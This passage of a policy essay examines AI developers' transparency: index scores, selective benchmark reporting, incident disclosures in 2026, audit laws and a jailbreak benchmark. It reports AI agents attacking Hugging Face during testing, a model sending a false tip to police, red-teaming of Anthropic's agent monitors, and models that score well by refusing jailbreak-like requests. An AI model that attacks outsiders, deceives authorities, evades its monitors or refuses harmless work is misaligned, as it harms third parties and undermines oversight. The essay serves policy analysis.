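|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 7 |
| Google | 41 | −6 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | 1 |
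| Midjourney | 14 | New | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | New | 0 |

The ranking changes if only the ten questions on risks and safeguards count. OpenAI rises from seventh to a tie for second, while Writer drops from second to sixth. Someone who used the overall score to choose a supplier on safety grounds would be misled about both companies.

### Why the average rose and fell

The average score on the index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Both the rise and the fall were due in large part to how the researchers ran the index.

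*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* asked 14 developers to write reports addressing the same 100 questions as the 2023 index, which had scored ten developers using only public information. The 14 developers each disclosed new information on about 17 questions. Publishing much of it was evidently little burden, since they did so once someone asked for it specifically and would print the answer.

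About 3 points of the 17-point fall in 2025 came from five fairly open developers dropping out of the index, and about 8 came from four newcomers that averaged 21.5. The rest came from the nine developers that appeared in both years, whose average fell from about 55 to 49.

Even the drop in the nine developers' scores does not show that they disclosed less. The researchers replaced 55 of the questions, revised 36 and kept only 9 unchanged, and they made several of them stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point for saying that its model generates text, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Mistral and Anthropic also stopped writing their own reports, so the researchers wrote them instead. Those two companies account for 42 of the roughly 50 points that the nine lost. Among the seven that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell by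 only a point or two.

The headline of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) is therefore stronger than the evidence, although the article mentions the change in criteria. The scores support the narrower claim that developers diverged. IBM and Writer disclosed more, while others withheld information they had once published. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025.

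Developers also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the developers it approached agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they got no score. One developer said its staff were too busy, and another said it was not an AI developer. Wan and colleagues' paper, which a journal published in 2026, is the same 2025 edition of the index.

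### Capabilities unraveled and risks did not

The index gives no point for a missing answer, just as a skeptical buyer is supposed to give no credit for one. If low scores drove away many customers, xAI and Midjourney would have had a strong reason to answer more of the questions. Both still scored 14, with no points for risks or safeguards.

Twelve of the 13 developers published tests of what their model could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk tests when they released it. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because capability results help to sell a product, while risk results could help someone to sue. Unraveling seems to work for AI where customers pay for the quality in question, but even there it produces claims that are hard to check. Only two developers released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and none said how much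 of the test material had been in the training data.

The five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from being near the top. In the theory, by contrast, each company would gain by publishing a bit more than the next.

The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, against 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. This gap is consistent with business customers asking harder questions, but the comparison covers only 13 companies, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. IBM may also have had less to lose by being open. It put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and a company that has spent far more has more secrets to protect.

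A larger sample gives little sign that users reward disclosure. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download and run. Nearly all had a *model card*, a document describing the model, and 75% of the cards included some safety information. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variance in how much the cards covered safety and other governance topics. The developer's identity mattered much more. The study counted keywords, so a card could get credit for a vague warning about harmful content, and it left out unpopular models, which may have had worse cards. Still, if users were choosing models for their safety documentation, there should have been some relationship between downloads and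 coverage.

### Reports that came late or never

The index covers only one model per developer, so it can miss what a developer discloses for other releases. OpenAI is one of the four that published risk results on time because its entry is based on its o3 model. It published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released the same year.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before it published anything about the model's safety tests, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Both companies had promised the Biden White House reports on "all new significant model public releases". That wording lets developers judge which releases are significant, and some people argued that it did not require a report on the day of release.

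During those few weeks of delay, outsiders could not tell whether Google had found something alarming in Gemini 2.5 Pro, had not finished testing it or was slow to write up the results. Transformer points out that it was unclear whether Google had run any safety tests. Stanford HAI notes that the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers, but Google had already launched the product by then.

Developers can also share safety evidence privately without publishing it. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups feared Google DeepMind was failing to keep its commitments by releasing models in a new way. Yet Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all still giving models to government testing bodies in the United States and Britain. So when a developer publishes no report, some people outside the company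 may still have seen the evidence, though customers have not.

Even when developers publish on time, readers may not learn much. Transformer quotes an independent analysis of the biological tests that OpenAI published for o1-preview, an earlier model. The analyst praised OpenAI for sharing the results but could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and was not sure that OpenAI could tell either.

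### Choosing the best of 27 entries

A shared test is supposed to let people compare developers. Chatbot Arena was the best-known one for AI models, and developers entered it voluntarily. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes and a 10-point lead just over 51%. The scores measure visitors' preferences rather than safety, but the problem that arose there could affect any test.

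*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could enter several versions of a model under false names, see the scores and withdraw the versions they did not want. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4, Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

Like shopping among certifiers, reporting only the best of several versions' scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on who happened to vote. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model and got 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 10. If these errors follow a bell curve, the best of two identical entries will be about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about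 15 and the best of 27 about 20.

The versions that developers enter differ from one another. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. If 27 versions differ in how much visitors like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck also affects their scores, the highest-scoring version will score about 45 points above the average. About 36 of those points will come from real differences and 9 from luck.

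The two parts behave differently after release. New votes wash out the 9 points of luck, but the other 36 stay.

This explains much of the argument that followed. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the company that runs the site, estimated that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect shrinks to nothing as votes accumulate. That is a plausible figure for luck. LMArena also correctly pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits. LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good test should help people find the best model.

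The estimate from Singh and colleagues is less reliable. They write in their summary that testing ten versions adds about 100 points, but in the main text that testing 20 adds about 50. More versions should add more points, so the two figures cannot come from the same assumptions. LMArena says that the original plot used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions, and the estimated gain depends almost entirely on that amount.

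But LMArena did not explain in its reply what the real part of the gain consists of. The version that Arena visitors like best may not be better at anything else. For Llama 4, Meta entered a version customized to please human judges. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. LMArena also added the downloadable version separately. Willison was disappointed by LMArena's first reply to the paper because, in his view, letting companies hide their worse results encourages them to game the ranking and deprives everyone else of useful information.

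Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere enters its models in the ranking. LMArena says that private testing was open to every developer and that its policy had been public since March 2024. LMArena had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, has since tightened its rules. It marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, which limits the effect of lucky scores (LMArena, 2025). To prevent a repeat of what Meta did, a developer that wants a score at launch must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release (Arena, 2026). The 2025 policy still gave private test results only to the developer, although Singh and colleagues' first request had been that every score be published permanently.

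The same selection could be worse in a safety test. A developer could try 27 versions of its safety training, release the one that scores best and publish an accurate figure. If nobody repeated the test, there would be no equivalent of new votes to correct for luck in the score. Readers would need to know there had been 27 attempts, but a system card has no standard place for that number.

### The incident disclosures of 2026

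Between July and September 2026, several large developers disclosed incidents or problems with their own testing. OpenAI was first, disclosing an attack its agents had carried out on Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported on a review of its own tests. Meta followed, and Google made its disclosure after a press report.

This resembles what happened when banks published their loan defaults after Citibank did. The theory of unraveling silence fits less well, because it predicts that the firm with the best news speaks first, and OpenAI's news was bad. Once OpenAI had shown that AI agents could attack outsiders during a test, a developer that stayed quiet risked looking as if it was hiding something, and one with minor incidents could gain by saying how minor they were.

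There are at least three other explanations, and they fit the order of events about as well:

- Developers may use the same outside contractors to build or run their tests. A fault in one contractor's set-up would then turn up at several companies at about the same time, whatever their customers thought of silence.
- Journalists may have forced the issue. Google's disclosure came after a press report, so it is poor evidence that silence had become costly by itself.
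- Lawyers may have advised it. An attack on another company's computers creates a victim who can sue or go to the police, and a developer may prefer to give its own account first.

OpenAI's disclosure is also weak evidence of what developers volunteer when nobody else knows about an incident. OpenAI could not count on secrecy, because Hugging Face was in a position to notice the attack and talk about it.

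Knowing when each company discovered its problems would help separate these explanations. If Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, then the disclosure prompted it to look for problems rather than to publish ones it already knew about. If Anthropic had known for months, the case that staying silent would have been damaging is stronger. If a shared contractor was the cause, the companies would have found similar faults at similar times.

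Incidents that left no usable trace outside the company are a better test of voluntary disclosure. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police left no such trace because it looked like spam, yet Anthropic disclosed it nearly twelve weeks later. This supports the view that silence had become uncomfortable, though by then reporters and officials were questioning the whole industry. OpenAI's record counts against that view, since it disclosed six incidents while tens of thousands were reportedly under investigation, though many of those may be trivial.

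Four companies in one summer are too small a sample to settle the question, but the likeliest reading is that OpenAI's disclosure raised suspicion of the others, and that victims and reporters did much to turn that suspicion into publication.

### Bad news withheld or tests never run

Nine of 13 developers publish no risk results at release. Some may be hiding bad results, and others may not have run the tests. The difference matters for policy because a duty to publish results would not require developers to run tests.

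In its responses to the index, Anthropic wrote that the information for 27 of the 100 items was proprietary and that it kept this information private to protect its competitive position. Taken literally, this means that the information exists. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publish 33 items, which leaves open whether it has the information. The index now gives a point to a developer that says it lacks a figure and names whoever holds it, for example the cloud company that knows how much energy the training used. The researchers have to take the developer's word that it lacks the figure.

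Outsiders can run their own tests on models that are already on sale. If models without published risk results did much worse than the others, missing results would be a bad sign, but the tests would not show why the developers had published none. The developers might have hidden bad results, or they might never have tested their models, which would probably do worse because their flaws had not been found and fixed.

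Records from before the release would be much better evidence. A test plan filed in advance with an outside body would show which results should exist, as would dated logs, a contractor's invoices or testimony from staff who ran the tests. But the developer, or people who have promised it confidentiality, hold nearly all of this evidence. Even a report that eventually appears, like Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, does not have to give the dates of its tests.

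Singh and colleagues could count Meta's 27 versions only because Meta tested them on a public website, where the researchers collected thousands of votes and worked out which developer was behind each unnamed model. Outsiders have no such data to collect when a company runs a safety test on its own computers.

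## Common testing and disclosure rules for AI developers

A government can order a company to hand over records that no researcher could collect. Several governments have begun to do so since 2025, while others have accepted promises from companies instead. The table compares ten schemes as they stood in December 2026. Most cover only "frontier" developers, those that train the most capable models. Each law sets its own threshold, usually by computing power or revenue. SB and AB stand for Senate Bill and Assembly Bill.

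| Scheme and status | Who must join | What somebody checks | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | What becomes public | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the EU market | Severe risks, with tests the developer selects | The developer, which may test its own model | No risk test results | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
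| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Developers that sign it | The same risks, usually with an outside evaluator | The developer | Summaries, where they help to manage the risk | It must show in another way that it complies with the Act |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | The law requires no outside evaluator | The framework and a report on each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
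| California SB 813 (signed September 2026) | No developer | AI risks, by the verifier's own methods | The developer, but the fee may not depend on the result | No findings about developers | Nothing |
| California AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | Auditors, from 2029 | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | The developer | The auditor's registration | An unregistered auditor may not sell audits |
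| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | The law requires no outside evaluator | The framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (passed 2026) | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the law, once a year | The developer | The framework | It breaks state law |
| White House accord (September 2026) | The six companies that signed | Internal controls | Presumably the company | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing enforceable |
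| Government testing agreements (voluntary) | Developers that agree | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The government | No fixed duty | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | The largest frontier developers | Risk management | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers | Reports go to federal overseers | Not yet law |

None of the ten requires developers to take the same test and publish the result, although such a requirement would do the most to help outsiders rank developers. The American state laws mostly require developers to publish documents they write themselves.

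### What the laws make developers reveal

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. With each new model, the developer must also summarize the risk assessments that its framework calls for. A developer that commits to few assessments therefore has little to publish and few commitments it could violate. But the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This makes developers' claims somewhat more verifiable in the economists' sense, provided that an investigator can later find out whether they were true.

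According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the idea behind the law is that companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. The law provides more for disclosure than for verification. Legislators responded to the bill's opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis.

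Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The California Legislature exempted these reports, and reports on the risks of internal use, from the public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without company names, so outsiders will learn how often incidents happen but not at which companies. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, such general statistics did not clearly make people more suspicious when someone disclosed nothing.

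New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach and requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois requires more checking. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clause of SB 315 that makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, which mainly means having a framework and following it. A developer with a weak framework and good records could pass, as polluting chemical plants could under Responsible Care after 2005.

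SB 813, one of California's two newest AI laws, does not require developers to undergo audits, though the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that it does. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate "independent verification organizations", which developers may hire. Each verifier must report to the state every year on its methods and funding, but does not have to publish what it found at any developer.

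A developer's main reason to hire an auditor is legal. If somebody sues over harm done by the developer's system, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The plaintiff would probably demand to see the full audit, so the court might see findings that customers never see. An earlier version of the bill would have shielded developers from such lawsuits.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they may not audit a company in which they have a financial interest or review their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the matter under review at that company during the past 12 months. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit and state whether the company followed its own safety standards. A September order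 by Governor Gavin Newsom moved the main preparations for both laws forward into 2027.

The EU AI Act binds developers who put a model on the European market, wherever they are based. Following the code of practice is one way to show compliance. Signers must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with exceptions such as when a developer searches for an evaluator without success. Signers send their reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act still binds Meta, which declined to sign the code.

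Federal rules in the United States remain voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on September 29. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and it is not enforceable in court. OpenAI and Anthropic have also had agreements since 2024 to let the federal government's AI testing center examine their models before release. The center employs its own testers, so it doesn't have to please a client, but developers can withdraw from the agreements.

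The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Members of both parties introduced it in the House in July 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators have mostly tested models through the same kind of connection that customers use. These tests show how a model answers, but not whether anyone at the company would notice if it misbehaved during internal use. Charnock and colleagues recommend *embedded assessments*, in which independent evaluators work in the developer's offices with roughly the same access as employees who do similar risk work. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses.

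In March 2026, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or get direct access to the infrastructure data. There were also so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

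That analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided the credits free, and the model that did the analysis came from the same family as the attackers. Nothing suggests that the gift softened the findings. But an evaluator that needs a developer's funding and model to examine the evidence can do much less if the developer stops cooperating. Public funding would remove part of this dependence. California already plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which could run openly available models for evaluators.

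The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's promise is for a continuing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should be there continuously and cover at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what it prevents them from doing, and whether its models behave as intended. They also think evaluators should get whatever else they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse, and that unresolved concerns should go to the board, and eventually to a government body if the board does nothing.

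Such an assessment tells the public something only if somebody publishes the findings. Charnock and colleagues list four options:

- no information at all
- a statement that the assessment took place
- a summary report
- a detailed report

Even the bare statement can be informative if it appears before anyone knows the result, because it removes the doubt Dye described about whether a silent developer has anything to report. The statement might also make developers less willing to host an assessment, since they could no longer hide a bad result.

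A summary is less useful than it seems if nearly every developer gets the same verdict. A detailed report can show how developers differ and what the evaluators could not examine. For example, readers who know that METR and Redwood could not query OpenAI's model can give less weight to those evaluators' conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive details but not merely unfavorable ones, and the evaluator would say whether a redaction affected the conclusions. However, a weakness the developer has not yet fixed is usually both sensitive and unfavorable. A fixed date for releasing the redacted passages would help, because the developer could then not withhold bad news indefinitely.

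### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company still depend on its staff to tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in an October 9 statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. The leaders denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said OpenAI was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi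 quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that the three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, says the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says that "talking to METR was my job" and believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports both accounts, along with Wang's warning that colleagues would now be afraid to speak.

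OpenAI has not said what the information was, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But OpenAI's remaining staff have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about contact with evaluators, and those who are unsure what they may share will probably say less. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on evaluators' access and legal protections in advance. If that agreement also listed what staff may share, employees could answer questions freely, and a company that dismissed someone could cite the rule they broke.

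### A jailbreak test with secret prompts

A common test avoids some of these difficulties because the tester doesn't need the developer's guidance. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, has built one for *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that anyone can download.

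They started with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, such as violent crime or privacy violations. Each model first got the plain requests. It then got the same requests rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, for example as part of a role-play. A group of AI judges, which the researchers had calibrated against human ratings, decided which responses were unsafe. The main result is the *resilience gap*:

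resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

On average, 11.08% of responses to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of responses under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smallest models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall average counts each of the eight models equally, the five larger ones had a mean gap of about −0.5 points. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

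That could mean that the models are robust, that they failed to understand the rewritten requests, that the judges made mistakes (they tended to call safe responses unsafe), or that the models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. A developer could train a model to refuse in this way, and it would score well while also refusing harmless requests with an odd format. Maple and colleagues advise reading the scores alongside a measure of the model's capabilities, because a model can be safe simply by doing nothing.

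MLCommons publishes its method and results but withholds the exact prompts, the reusable templates and the code. Publishing them would give attackers tested tools, and developers could train their models to refuse those particular prompts. But without them, readers cannot rerun the test or judge whether the attacks were any good. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can review the evidence instead, so the public has to trust whoever authorizes them. AILuminate, a companion benchmark from MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts per language. MLCommons publishes some of them for practice and uses the rest in the official test, a compromise that suits ordinary requests better than attacks.

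It would be premature for governments to adopt this version as an official test. It covers single text prompts but not agents that use tools, which caused the incidents of 2026, so a developer could pass and still have the problem that prompted the law. The samples are also so small that, if a model gets each plain request once, a single response changes its starting score for one kind of harm by more than four points. Ziosi describes the general dilemma that rules made too early can entrench ineffective policies, while rules made too late leave people exposed. A law can ease this dilemma by naming a body to update the test instead of writing the test into the statute, and by letting developers publish better evidence of their own.

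Anyone can run a downloadable model without its developer's permission, so the benchmark, unlike most laws, can cover foreign developers that no American or European regulator can easily reach. Closed models already on sale can also be tested if the seller allows it. For unreleased models, the tester needs the developer's consent or a law that requires access.

### Who should run the scheme

Someone has to choose the tests, hire the testers and deal with developers that fail. The current proposals would give this job to private verifiers, insurers, the industry itself or a public agency.

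Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies do and cannot keep rules up to date. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to compete at achieving them. Competing verifiers would have a reason to develop better tests and could change them without waiting for a new law. In 2026, Connecticut passed a pilot program that lets it approve up to five verifiers.

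AI Frontiers' essay objects that a developer would usually choose and pay its own verifier. SB 813 forbids a fee that depends on the result, but the verifier would still have a reason to please the developer, because it would want next year's contract. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer, whatever it reports, and has a 90% chance of keeping the contract after a favorable report but only 50% after a critical one. Honest criticism would then cost it $800,000 on average in the next year alone. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A verifier that depends on fees would probably feel more pressure than METR, a nonprofit with an unusually strong reputation to protect.

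The state could assign verifiers, as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a government can only check whether verifiers' results are valid by running its own tests, which duplicates their work. In Gujarat, however, repeating a random sample of the auditors' tests was enough.

Few people are qualified to do this work, and they move between employers. Dean Ball, who proposed a version of private verification, now works at OpenAI, and Tino Cuéllar, who worked on the Carnegie report on SB 53 that Ziosi co-wrote, now works at Anthropic. These moves are not evidence of bad faith, but a 12-month rule about past responsibilities does not cover someone who hopes to work for a developer next year.

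The essay's alternative is compulsory insurance, because insurers risk their own capital on their judgments. Thomas replies that cyber insurers struggled for decades because security data were secret and soon out of date. When they finally reduced their customers' risk, they did so by insisting on basics such as prompt software updates. Insurers might therefore stop the worst practices at AI companies without being able to recognize the best. Capped policies and private inspection reports would further limit their usefulness.

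### A compulsory club of competitors

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, wants AI developers to regulate one another under government supervision. His model is FINRA, the body that every American brokerage firm must join to trade securities. Fees from its more than 3,000 members fund a budget of $1.3 billion. FINRA writes the rules and can fine or expel members, while a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules and hears appeals. Small rule changes can take effect at once, and the agency then has 60 days to reverse them.

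For AI, Congress would require every developer above some size to join a similar body, which could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum. In April 2026 every major developer except xAI belonged to the Forum voluntarily. The new body could hire staff from the companies and would have enough income to match company salaries. It could require a set of safety tests before release and suspend any model released without them. Because membership would be compulsory, a careful developer would no longer lose customers to a rival that cut its testing short.

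A federal statute would also settle the antitrust question. American law lets competitors share safety research fairly freely, but if they agreed to hold back new models until all had passed a test, a court might treat that as an agreement to restrict supply. That uncertainty discourages the cooperation that would matter most. Congress wrote FINRA's structure into law, so FINRA's members can agree on common standards without breaking antitrust law. State schemes give weaker protection. SB 813 requires California to bring engineers from competing AI companies into its working groups, but federal antitrust law generally exempts what the companies agree on only if the state has adopted a clear policy of replacing competition and actively supervises it.

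Members would write the tests they have to pass, which is an obvious weakness. Thomas expects about a dozen members, each with great political influence, and suggests independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to step in. He points out that a handful of companies is easier to watch than thousands of brokers, among whom the fraudster Bernard Madoff could hide. But a dozen companies can also agree more easily on a pass mark that suits them all, so the supervising agency would need to require scores to be published from the start.

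Cost is a smaller worry for developers of frontier models, which already spend billions on computing, but it is a real concern for companies that spend less. A $2 million audit is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $20 million. SB 53 addresses this by putting most duties on large developers, and California legislators raised the revenue threshold while considering the bill. A small company could still train a dangerous model and be exempt from most duties, so Thomas would also count computing power and research spending when deciding which developers to cover.

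### A public agency with private testers

A public agency doesn't depend on developers for business, can demand documents from them and can compare all their results. The usual objection is that it will lack expertise. Government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who understand the newest models, and a test that takes an agency two years to write may be outdated by the time it is finished. BSA, a software industry group, called SB 813's framework for verifiers premature even after legislators had removed a proposed state commission and the safety standards it was to develop.

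California may now bring some of this back. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations from a state agency advised by four outside experts, including Hadfield. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the recommendations. The state would set minimum standards and license private verifiers, and developers would have to submit to testing during training, development and use. Officials would consider assigning verifiers to developers. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and the state could order a dangerous system to shut down.

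According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state would also see the verifiers' unredacted findings, and developers would have to prove that they comply. This should make officials much better informed. How much customers and insurers learn depends on what the state publishes. A legislature could easily adopt the testing but keep the results confidential, as California's did with incident reports under SB 53.

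None of this is law. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgent bill could take effect the day the governor signs it, but would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Wiblin supports the plan but warns that there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every large developer in depth. If the law takes effect before there are enough evaluators, the state will have to choose between testing a few things well at every company and approving many things without properly checking them.
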